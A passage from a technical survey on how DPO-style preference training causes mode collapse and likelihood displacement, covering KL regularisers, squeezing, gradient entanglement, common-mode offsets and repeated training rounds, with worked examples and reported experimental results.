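The forward KL term preserves much less of the probability of "Smoke". With $\gamma=0.1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimum gives "Ash" 59.99% and "Smoke" about 0.01%. With $\gamma=0.01$, the largest value that Fisch and colleagues used in their main experiment, the odds of "Ash" over "Smoke" are about $10^{15}$ to 1. So the term makes the optimum finite and preserves probability on responses that nobody compared, but when its weight is small, it preserves hardly any on the losing response in a pair.

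In a network with shared parameters, the forward term may also be too weak to stop probability from moving to responses outside the training pairs. A policy that gives half its probability to nonsense, and otherwise copies the reference policy, has a forward divergence of only $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If the reference policy gives the nonsense a probability of $10^{-20}$, the reverse divergence is about 22. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) therefore adds the reverse divergence to the DPO loss. This requires fresh samples from the policy throughout training, but the samples don't need labels.

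HyPO kept the policy closer to the reference than DPO did when both were tested on TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts and summaries, using two sizes of the Pythia language model. Averaged over three runs, the reverse divergence from the reference policy with 1.4 billion parameters was 44.9 after DPO and 27.1 after HyPO. With 2.8 billion, it was 69.0 after DPO and 49.0 after HyPO. The win rate as judged by GPT-4, also averaged over three runs, was 42% for DPO and 46% for HyPO in the smaller model, and 44% and 51% in the larger one. HyPO's lower divergence is direct evidence that the DPO loss leaves the policy free to move away from the reference, but it doesn't show whether HyPO's summaries were more varied.

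Other proposals restore a restraint on this shift in probability without sampling from the policy during training. Jiang and colleagues add a term that raises the probability of the text used to train the reference policy, which has much the same effect as a forward KL term. Guo and colleagues rewrite the DPO loss as a sum that includes a regulariser, and argue that standard DPO oversimplifies this regulariser. They find that approximating the complete regulariser removes the underdetermination.

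### Tests on summaries and dialogue

Fisch and colleagues tested their remedies mainly on biased data. They trained a reward model on the human comparisons in TL;DR and used this "oracle" to relabel every pair, so they could later score summaries by the same standard. The oracle gave the longer summary the higher score in 61% of the pairs that differed noticeably in length. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, in steps of 10 percentage points.

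On each set, they trained a small model, PaLM 2-XS, for 10,000 steps with DPO, IPO and four of their own methods. The first used distillation alone, the second used DPO with the forward KL term, and the third combined the two. The fourth distilled from an ensemble of five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. They tuned $\beta$ separately for each method, trying values from 0.01 to 100 for the DPO variants, and measured how much the average oracle reward rose above that of the model before preference training.

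| Share of pairs won by the longer summary | Reported result |
|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | All three distillation methods beat DPO and IPO ($p<0.01$); the ensemble was generally best |
| 60% | No significant difference claimed |
| 70% and 80% | Distillation from one reward model was best and beat DPO and IPO ($p<0.01$) |

The 60% set is closest to the oracle's natural rate of 61%, so the clear gains are all on data whose length bias differs from the evaluation's. DPO with the forward KL term alone had no advantage over the distillation methods, which suggests that most of the gain came from the reward model.

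The ensemble's success seems to have more to do with length than with leakage. When the training pairs favoured short summaries, the policy mostly matched reward models trained on data that favoured long ones, which helped because the oracle also favours long summaries. This robustness is useful, but a method could achieve it without addressing probability outside the training pairs.

Training curves in an appendix give better evidence on leakage. Adding the forward KL term reduced the fall in probability of both preferred and rejected responses, and slowed the policy's departure from the reference. The term used samples from the reference policy rather than the training pairs, so the smaller fall did not simply come from training directly on those pairs.

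The methods performed nearly equally well on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, where Fisch and colleagues introduced no bias. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the ensemble beat the model before preference training 65.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% for distillation from one reward model and 64.2% for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble won 49.7% of the time and lost 46.9%, while distillation from one reward model won and lost 48.2% each.

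Two models with nearly equal win rates can differ considerably in how much they have collapsed. The judge compares one response from each model at a time, so a model that gives the same good answer on every attempt can score as well as one that gives many different good answers.

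## How gradient steps shift probability between responses

Practitioners usually stop DPO long before the loss reaches its lowest value, so the policy they get depends on the steps that training takes. Those steps can shift probability to a response that no labeller preferred, partly because of shared parameters and partly because of the softmax function, which turns a network's scores into probabilities.

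### A push up and a push down

DPO's loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $m$ is the margin. Differentiating it gives the direction in which a gradient step moves the parameters:

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l)\big]$$

The first gradient in the brackets raises the log-probability of the preferred response, and the second lowers that of the rejected one. Both are multiplied by the weight $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. The reference policy affects only this weight. At $\beta=0.1$ the weight is 0.05 at the start, 0.027 at a margin of 10 and 0.0007 at a margin of 50.

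The push up on a preferred token and the push down on a rejected one can differ in strength even though they share a weight. At each position, a language model gives every token a score, or logit, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities, $p_i=e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of $\log p_k$ is $1-p_k$ with respect to the token's own logit and $-p_i$ with respect to any other logit $z_i$. If the preferred token has a probability of 90% and the rejected token has a probability of 1%, the push on the preferred token's logit is 0.1 times the weight, while the push on the rejected token's logit is 0.99 times the weight, almost ten times as strong.

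*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which concerns models that take images as well as text, attributes instability in DPO to rejected responses that are already easy to tell apart from the preferred ones. The shared weight should shrink for such pairs, but often shrinks too little. This is consistent with the numbers above, where a margin of 10 at $\beta=0.1$ still leaves the weight at 54% of its starting value. On this account, the instability comes from the unregulated push on the rejected response rather than from preference training itself.

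### The effect of pushing down an unlikely token

Suppose a step of size $\eta$ pushes down token $l$ and does nothing else. The derivatives above give the change in each logit:

$$\Delta z_l=-\eta\,(1-p_l),\qquad \Delta z_i=\eta\,p_i\quad (i\neq l)$$

Every other logit rises in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of these tokens gets the largest increase. For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 to four single-token cat names. The table shows the result of one step with $\eta=1$ in three cases.

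| Name | Before | "Gregory" down | "Ash" down | "Smoke" up and "Gregory" down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.439 | 0.398 |
| Smoke | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.442 | 0.540 |
| Misty | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
| Gregory | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.002 |

When the step pushes down only "Gregory", that name loses less than one percentage point, but "Ash" gains more than eight. Most of the gain comes from "Smoke" and "Misty", which the label didn't cover. Five steps of this size bring "Ash" to 97%, which is mode collapse onto a name that never won a comparison.

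For a small step, a token gains probability only if

$$p_i>\sum_j p_j^2-p_l$$

When "Gregory" is the rejected name, the threshold is 0.448, and only "Ash" exceeds it and gains probability. When "Ash" is the rejected name, the threshold is negative, so all the other names gain. A peaked distribution therefore becomes more concentrated when training pushes down an unlikely token, and spreads out when it pushes down the leading one.

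In the last column, both pushes act at the same position, so the terms that depend on the current probabilities cancel. The result is the same as in the earlier case of one free parameter per response, where only the pair's two logits move and the preferred response always gains probability.

The cancellation requires both tokens to follow exactly the same text, and two long responses share the same text only until their first differing token. After that point, the rejected response's tokens follow different text from the chosen response's, so no upward push offsets the downward one.

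### Squeezing in trained models

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, for a classifier with fixed features, a gradient step that pushes down one class always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely remaining class. The effect on the other classes depends on the distribution. In a simulation with 50 classes, they pushed down a class with a probability of about $10^{-5}$. The most likely class gained a lot of probability and all the others lost some, including three that had been fairly likely. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, most of the probability it lost went to those three.

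The theory predicts that squeezing depends on where the training pairs come from. If people or other models wrote the responses, the policy may assign the rejected ones very low probability, and squeezing should be strong. Rejected responses sampled from the policy itself tend to have higher probability, so squeezing should be weaker. Ren and Sutherland suggest this as one reason why training on a policy's own samples often works better.

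They tested the account on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 comparisons from either Anthropic's dialogues or UltraFeedback, a dataset with AI-generated feedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the two training responses, paraphrases of each, and unrelated text.

During DPO, the probability of the preferred response typically rose at first and then fell, while that of the rejected response fell faster. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell in probability faster than the response itself, but more slowly than paraphrases of the rejected one. The upward push on the preferred response and the downward push on the rejected one therefore both carried over to similar text. Neither push alone explains why nearly all the tracked text became less likely.

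To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's top-rated next token at each position in each preferred response. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For a response of 100 tokens, this would mean that the geometric mean of the top token's probability rose from 32% to 53%.

This is good evidence that next-token distributions became more peaked, but weaker evidence that one whole response took most of the probability. Each prediction is conditioned on the text of the preferred response rather than on the model's own earlier choices, so the top tokens need not form a sentence. The proof also covers only the downward push with fixed features. Ren and Sutherland leave its interaction with the upward push to later work.

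Two further results fit the squeezing account. Longer fine-tuning on preferred responses before DPO made the probability of the tracked responses fall faster during DPO, as expected if fine-tuning makes the distribution more peaked and rejected responses less likely. In the other experiment, the model was fine-tuned on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected responses would be more likely when DPO began lowering their probability. The probability of the tracked responses then fell more slowly, and the top tokens gained less.

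The change also improved the answers of a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before DPO, the model trained on both kinds of response won only 47% of comparisons with the ordinary one, as one might expect after training on rejected answers. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. Ren and Sutherland excluded responses that had degenerated into repetition, which they found were less common with the new method. They didn't measure whether the remaining answers were more varied.

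Squeezing raises the probability of the preferred response only where its tokens are already the most likely. Elsewhere, it strengthens whatever the model already favoured, which could be a good answer, a cliché or a repeated phrase. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) restates this result and likewise links repetition to the downward push on rejected responses.

### When the preferred response loses probability

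*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) was an early report of likelihood displacement and linked it to pairs whose wording is nearly identical. Its remedy, DPO-Positive, adds a penalty whenever the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy.

The DPO gradient gives a simple condition for displacement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and let $c$ be the learning rate times the shared weight. After a small step of plain gradient descent on one pair,

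$$\Delta\log\pi(y_w)=c\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi(y_l)=c\,\big(g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big)$$

The margin rises by $c\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative. But the preferred response becomes less likely whenever $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, which happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger. Yuan and colleagues gave a general account of this coupling in 2025 and called it gradient entanglement.

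Displacement can occur without long responses or conflicting data. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues report it after training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt comes from the Persona dataset and asks whether the model agrees with a statement. After a pass of supervised fine-tuning, they used DPO to train the model to prefer one token to another. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

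| Model | Training pair | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | "Yes" with a leading space |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Razin and colleagues call the displacement in the first row benign, because the tokens that gained probability mean the same as the preferred one. They call displacement catastrophic when the probability goes to much worse responses, as in the other three rows. They found similar results with IPO and in models without the initial fine-tuning.

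The softmax effect can't explain these falls. Both tokens follow the same prompt, so the terms that cause squeezing cancel. The explanation has to involve shared parameters. A language model computes a vector at each position, the hidden state $h$, and has a fixed-length vector $W_i$ for each token in its vocabulary. The logit of token $i$ is $W_i\cdot h$. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_w-W_l$, which changes the logit of any token $i$ in proportion to

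$$W_i\cdot(W_w-W_l)$$

Training on a comparison between two tokens can raise the probability of a third. Suppose one coordinate of the token vectors measures how negative an answer is, with −1 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its hidden state towards less negative answers. A step of size 2 in that direction changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by 2, −2 and −4. If the model initially gave these answers 10%, 85% and 5% of the time, it now gives them 86%, 13.5% and 0.1% of the time. The odds of "No" over "Never" have risen from 17 to about 126, so the DPO loss has fallen, even though the model now usually answers "Yes".

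In a real model, the token vectors have thousands of dimensions and also change during training. Razin and colleagues prove that the same products matter in this case, though their analysis treats each hidden state as a free parameter and assumes very small steps.

### Which pairs cause displacement

For longer responses, the similarity of hidden states also matters. Razin and colleagues define a centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and rejected responses, it is

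$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement, but uses sums of hidden states instead of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's probability.

They tested the score by training on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, selected at five levels from the lowest scores to the highest. In every model they tried, the probability of the preferred responses fell more in groups with higher scores and rose in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed as the cause, didn't predict displacement. This also limits how far the bag-of-words case applies to real models, because the result in that case depends on shared wording.

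High scores were common when the rejected response was longer than the preferred one. Almost all pairs of hidden states in these models have a positive product, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score. Selecting training pairs by the raw score would therefore also select them by length. For the next experiment, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that corrects for length.

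That experiment was meant to make two instruction-tuned models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and refusals were labelled as better than compliant answers. For over 70% of prompts, both responses were refusals, so a separate reward model chose between them. DPO instead lowered the refusal rate of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8% and that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%.

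Training on all the pairs lowered refusal rates, even though the model itself had generated both responses in each pair. Sampling from the policy therefore doesn't reliably prevent displacement, even if it weakens squeezing. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the preferred response also raised them, but by less.

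Discarding 95% of the data is a large loss, but keeping more than about 15% brought the problem back. The selection also tends to remove pairs of similar responses, which is a drawback for preserving variety because these pairs may include the near-ties where people's preferences are most evenly split.

Displacement alone isn't mode collapse. The output may become more varied if the lost probability spreads over many paraphrases of the preferred response. But if it moves to one opposite answer, as in the "No" and "Never" example, the model collapses onto a response that nobody chose. The preferred response's probability falls in both cases, so measuring it can't distinguish them.

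### A shift shared by both responses

In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure, in which a model repeats one irrelevant token while still ranking responses correctly. They trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four responses about driving. Their loss used each response's average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. On new sets, the model gave the best response the highest score 99.5% of the time. But when it generated text, 96% of its samples were degenerate, and almost all of these repeated the meaningless token "textt".

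Collapse also occurred in some form in 14 of 17 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Twelve collapsed onto a single token, and two mostly cycled through forms of one word, such as "crash". Some needed up to six times the standard amount of training. Of the three that didn't collapse, two were trained for at most three times the standard amount, so Llama-3.2-3B is the only clear exception. Updating all of a model's parameters, instead of a small set of added ones, also led to collapse.

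Li and colleagues trace the failure to the final hidden state. At each position, they subtracted the untrained model's hidden state from the trained model's. They found that the differences shared a large component, a vector $b$ that was nearly the same across positions, prompts, and both preferred and rejected responses. They call $b$ the common-mode offset.

A ranking loss depends only on differences between scores, so a shift that lowers all scores together hardly affects it. In four collapsing runs, the offset alone lowered the log-probabilities of both kinds of response by 15 to 65 per token, but changed the gap between them by at most 2.7 on average. It affected the tokens in the vocabulary much less evenly. Adding the offset $b$ to the hidden state changes the logit of token $i$ by $W_i\cdot b$, and one token can gain far more than the rest.

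Several interventions suggest that the offset helps cause the collapse. Adding it to an untrained model made the irrelevant token dominate on every test prompt, while adding random vectors of the same length did not. Subtracting half of the resulting logit changes from the collapsed Llama-2 model reduced degenerate output from 100% to 0% on 60 prompts. Lowering only the logit of "textt" worked less well, because the model then moved to the next token that the offset favoured.

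The squeezing effect doesn't predict which token wins, because it strengthens tokens that already lead, and the base models typically gave the winning tokens log-probabilities 17 to 39 below their top choice. A gap of 17 means the top choice was about 24 million times as likely. Squeezing could still add to the concentration once the offset has lifted a token into the lead.

A token overtakes the leading token only after its gain from the offset exceeds its initial gap to that token. Li and colleagues call the ratio of this gain to the gap the dose. Across 510 snapshots of training, no token led at a majority of positions while its median dose was below one. A dose above one doesn't guarantee collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 without collapsing.

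### Why ordinary DPO avoids this collapse

The collapse depends strongly on how wide the gap gets before the loss stops widening it much. Li and colleagues measure this by a loss's demand, the gap per token at which the gradient's weight has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. For DPO at $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls that far at a total gap of about 50. Their UltraFeedback responses average 182 tokens, so the demand is about 0.3 per token. Their own loss averages over tokens instead of summing, and its demand is about 42. SimPO, a popular loss that also averages and has no reference policy, has a demand between these two.

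The table compares runs that trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs. The last column shows how often a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the trained model's response higher than the original model's.

| Loss | Amount of training | Demand per token | Dose | Degenerate samples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | standard | 42 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Same, with a reference policy | standard | 42 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
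| SimPO | standard | 2.4 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | three times | 2.4 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | standard | 0.3 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | three times | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference policy to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so DPO's protection seems to come from its low demand. DPO still produced an offset, but it was small and spread its effect over many tokens. Supervised fine-tuning on the driving data, which used no comparisons, also produced a shared offset. The ranking loss is therefore not the only cause of the shift, but it influences the shift's direction and size.

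SimPO's low win rate at the standard amount of training reflects a different failure. Its probability spread to unlikely tokens, and the samples became strings of unrelated words. These samples show almost no problem on a test for repetition, and might even score better on a simple measure of variety.

To prevent collapse, Li and colleagues subtract the current offset from the hidden states of rejected responses when computing the ranking loss, so that enlarging the offset does less to reduce the loss. They also penalise the offset's length, its largest effects on the vocabulary, or both. Combined with a supervised term for the preferred response, these changes prevented collapse in four base models at up to three times the standard amount of training. Accuracy at ranking pairs of responses stayed between 94% and 96%. On Llama-2 at three times the standard amount of training, the supervised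 term alone, DPO-Positive and a third method each left 71% to 81% of the displaced probability on one token.

The full remedy's advantage over the supervised term alone was smaller on UltraFeedback, where they won 65% and 64% of comparisons with the original model, respectively. The remedy was also less reliable at six times the standard amount of training. In OLMo-2, blocking one route to collapse led the model to repeat forms of a single word instead.

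### Ranking accuracy and the quality of generated text

Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, Li and colleagues found that models that ranked new comparisons more accurately tended to generate worse responses. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78 under Skywork-Reward-V2 and −0.79 under a second reward model, ArmoRM, so the result isn't specific to one of them.

Much of the correlation comes from differences between losses. The DPO runs ranked 63% to 64% of pairs correctly and won about two thirds of their comparisons, while the SimPO runs ranked 67% to 76% correctly and won at most 10%. The 17 runs are enough to show that ranking accuracy is a poor guide when choosing between such losses, but not that a DPO run would produce worse text if its accuracy rose by a point or two. Also, the judges were reward models, which may share blind spots.

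Most of these runs started from base models, without the usual supervised fine-tuning. In a separate test, Li and colleagues trained a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with SimPO's published settings, and no token came to dominate. After the standard amount of training, the model won 63% of comparisons with its starting model. After three times as much training, it won only 34%, although its ranking accuracy had risen from 67% to 75%.

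Li and colleagues acknowledge that they used only two datasets and ran most settings with a single random seed. They also chose the penalty strengths using the driving data, and their tests of the remedy at six times the standard amount of training used only OLMo models.

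## Repeated rounds of preference training

Engineers often run preference training more than once. The trained model generates responses, people or a scoring model compare them, DPO trains the model on the comparisons, and the updated model generates the next batch. In online training, the model generates new responses for every training step. Whether repeated rounds lead to mode collapse depends largely on which model serves as the reference in each round and which model generates the responses.

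### Moving and fixed reference policies

Suppose each round's result becomes the reference policy for the next round. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model and every round reaches its optimum, round $t$ multiplies each response's probability by the same factor as the round before:

$$\pi_t(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{t-1}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Starting from $\pi_0=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and applying this $k$ times gives

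$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the optimum of a single round with penalty strength $\beta/k$. Each round's KL penalty limits only the distance from the previous round's policy, so nothing keeps the model near the original. In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the probabilities are as follows.

| Rounds | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ |
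|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.783 | 0.196 | 0.022 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 0.030 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.00000002 |

Even when two responses are nearly tied, many rounds of training concentrate probability on one of them. At $\beta=0.1$, "Smoke" has 31% of the combined probability of "Smoke" and "Ash" after one round, and 2% after five. Engineers can compensate by raising $\beta$, since five rounds at 0.5 give the same result as one round at 0.1.

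If the original model stays the reference policy throughout, every exact round has the same optimum, so the probability of $a$ stays at 0.60 however many rounds there are. Engineers can also use a reference policy between the original and current policies, proportional to $\pi_t^{\rho}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\rho}$. The effect of the rewards then builds up as $1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots$, which approaches $1/(1-\rho)$, so repeated rounds approach the result of one round with penalty strength $\beta(1-\rho)$. At $\beta=1$ and $\rho=0.8$, the probability of $a$ levels off at about 0.97.

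A moving reference policy also accumulates labelling noise. Suppose people like two responses equally and 100 of them compare the pair in each round. The estimated log odds will typically be off by about 0.2, which shifts the policy's log odds by 2 at $\beta=0.1$. With a moving reference policy, these errors add up like a random walk, so after 25 rounds the policy typically favours one response by log odds of around 10, which is odds of about 22,000 to 1. If the reference policy is fixed and training uses only the newest labels, each round's error replaces the last one, and the odds are typically around 7 to 1.

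### Comparisons between the model's own responses

Comparing new responses from the policy can correct the shift of probability to text that nobody has compared. The "Gregory" policy gave 98% of its probability to a name that appeared in no training pair. If that policy generated 1,000 new pairs, about 40 would include a different name, and labellers could reject "Gregory" in those. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) make this argument for online data in general in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*. A fixed dataset is less useful for evaluating a policy that has moved away from it, whereas new samples cover what the policy now produces.

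But new samples include few of the responses that the policy has almost stopped giving. After one exact round at $\beta=0.1$, the policy gives $b$ about once in a thousand responses, so there is a 38% chance that 1,000 new responses won't include it. If misleading labels had caused the fall, the next round might contain nothing to correct them. A policy that always gives the same response produces only pairs of identical responses, and comparing those teaches it nothing. The formula for $k$ rounds doesn't account for this problem because it assumes exact preference rates for every pair.

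### How sampling changes the optimum

Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on how often each pair appears, as long as every response can appear. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that this is true only under that model. When no set of rewards fits people's preferences, DPO finds a compromise that depends on the mix of pairs, and collecting more data with the same mix doesn't change that compromise.

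IPO's optimum depends on the mix even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If both responses in each pair are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big]\right)$$

For example, nearly all the draws might be nonsense that loses to $a$ 99.9% of the time and to $b$ 99.8% of the time. The two averages are then almost equal, and with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, IPO sets the odds of $a$ over $b$ at 1.01 to 1. If every draw is either $a$ or $b$, the odds are 5.3 to 1. As a model improves, its samples contain less nonsense, so IPO favours the better of two good responses more strongly.

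*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this for preferences with a few good responses and a long tail of poor ones. Shifting the samples towards the top of the ranking then widens the gaps among the good responses. In other cases, some gaps can shrink. If the samples in the three-response example are all $a$ instead of an equal mix, the odds of $a$ over $b$ rise from 4.3 to 5.3, but those of $b$ over $c$ fall from 10 to 6.7. The corresponding theorem for DPO is weaker because it covers only small changes in sampling and has an error term that is negligible only when the gaps are already large.

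Sampling can change which response IPO ranks first. Suppose response A beats B and C 51% of the time each, and B beats C 99% of the time. If all three are sampled equally often, IPO ranks B first because of its large win over C. If C hardly ever appears, IPO ranks A first. The response that a policy collapses onto can therefore depend on which responses people compared.

### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues introduced online IPO, which draws both responses in each pair from the current policy while the reference policy stays fixed. A separate preference model, trained on human comparisons, estimates how often people would prefer one response to the other. The loss includes both possible labels, each weighted by its estimated probability. This avoids treating a near-tie as a certain preference, as happens when each pair has a single label.

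Training has no further average effect once the policy satisfies

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}\big[p^*(y\succ y')\big]\right)$$

The policy appears on both sides because it has to beat its own responses. Calandriello and colleagues show that this policy is the Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, meaning that neither player could do better by changing only their own policy. Each player chooses a policy, and their score is the rate at which people prefer its responses to the opponent's, minus their own KL penalty, plus the opponent's KL penalty.

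In the three-response example, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the equilibrium gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. Ordinary IPO with equal sampling gives 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, so drawing samples from the current policy adds very little concentration here. Updating the reference policy adds far more. If the exact result of each round became the reference policy for the next, the odds of $a$ over $b$ would reach about 3,400 to 1 after five rounds.

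Calandriello and colleagues prove that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a point at which online DPO stops changing the policy. They also compared online DPO with online IPO on a summarisation model with 770 million parameters, using the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred online IPO's summaries 61% of the time. They compared only quality, so the experiment doesn't establish which method kept more variety.

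### Conditions for stability and collapse

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* also analyses what happens after many exact rounds. It uses the mixed reference policy described above, with $\rho$ as the weight on the current policy. A share $\lambda$ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution. For IPO, the rounds converge to a single policy from any starting point if

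$$\rho+\frac{\lambda}{2\beta}\,\big\|P-\tfrac12\big\|<1$$

Here $P$ is the table of preference rates, and the norm (the largest singular value) measures how far those rates are from even. In the three-response example the norm is 0.47. With a fixed reference policy and samples only from the current policy, the condition guarantees convergence when $\beta$ is above 0.23. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the rounds in the example also converge at $\beta=0.1$. Even when the rounds converge, the resulting policy may give the same response nearly every time.

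Rounds can fail to converge when preferences form a cycle. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with probability $\tfrac12+d$, and the last beats the first at the same rate. Starting near equal probabilities, IPO keeps oscillating if

$$\rho^2+\frac{d^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

For majorities of 70%, a fixed reference policy and samples only from the current policy, the policy oscillates when $\beta$ is below about 0.12. For DPO, the second term is 16 times as large, so oscillation occurs below about 0.46. If the reference policy moves fully each round, neither method settles at any $\beta$. At a small $\beta$, the policy may strongly favour one response after one round and another after the next, so someone who tested the policy after only one round could mistake the oscillation for collapse.

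Collapse occurs when preferences form a consistent ranking, in which a higher-ranked response does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every alternative, and better against some. The paper proves that, under such a ranking, both IPO and DPO with $\rho=1$ approach the policy that always gives the top response. With $\rho<1$, the top response's probability can still come arbitrarily close to one as $\beta(1-\rho)$ falls.

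The paper concludes that a more diverse reference policy cannot fundamentally prevent this, because its influence fades over the rounds. That seems too strong for $\rho<1$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, DPO's long-run result fully retains the original reference policy's odds, while the rewards count $1/(1-\rho)$ times as much as in a single round. A reference policy that strongly favoured the less popular responses could still offset some of the concentration.

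The paper also lists sampling more from the current policy as a cause of collapse, but its results give this little support. Its lower bound on the top response's probability under IPO depends on $\lambda(1-\lambda)$, so it is strongest when half the samples come from the current policy and gives no information when all of them do. For DPO, the bound weakens steadily as $\lambda$ rises.

The experiments simulate the exact updates and train no language model. They use HelpSteer, whose raters scored responses on five attributes. For each prompt, the researchers took four responses, picked a random attribute for each pair and turned the difference in scores into a preference rate. This produced 4,924 consistent rankings and 118 cycles. The number of cycles is weak evidence of how often people's preferences are cyclic, since comparing different pairs on different attributes can itself create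 cycles.

With consistent rankings, a smaller $\beta$ or a larger $\rho$ made the final policy more concentrated under both methods. When the researchers varied $\lambda$ separately, a larger share of samples from the current policy slightly increased the final policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. In these simulations, the penalty strength and the movement of the reference policy affected concentration much more than the source of the responses did. Because the updates use exact preference rates, the simulations can't reproduce the loss of responses that a real model stops sampling.

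### Diversity measured across rounds

*Progress or Regress?* (2024) found that the variety of a model's solutions fell steadily over rounds of training on its own output. This happened with DPO and also with supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons, so comparisons can't be the only cause. DPO kept slightly more variety in meaning than supervised fine-tuning did.

*DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) measured variety over six rounds of DPO with Mistral-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH. In each round, the model wrote 10 or 50 solutions per problem, and training used up to five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The previous round's model served as the reference policy, with $\beta=0.4$. Variety fell from round to round, and fell further with 50 solutions per problem than with 10. This may be because 50 attempts more often include both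 a correct and an incorrect solution, which gives more training pairs.

The $\beta/k$ formula doesn't explain the loss of variety among correct solutions. By this formula, six rounds at $\beta = 0.4$ act like one round at 0.067, but exact training preserves the odds between equally rewarded solutions at any penalty strength. Variety probably fell because of the limited number of samples, shared parameters or an extra term in the training loss that raised the probability of the preferred solutions. The model had written these solutions itself, so common ones would have received more of this boost.

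Qin and colleagues' remedy keeps solutions from all earlier rounds, removes outliers and selects varied solutions for the training pairs. The table compares its best round with the best round of plain repetition, for 50 solutions per problem. Both diversity scores are for correct solutions.

| Problems | Method | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Solved in one attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
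|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Plain repetition | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K | With remedy | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| MATH | Plain repetition | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH | With remedy | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

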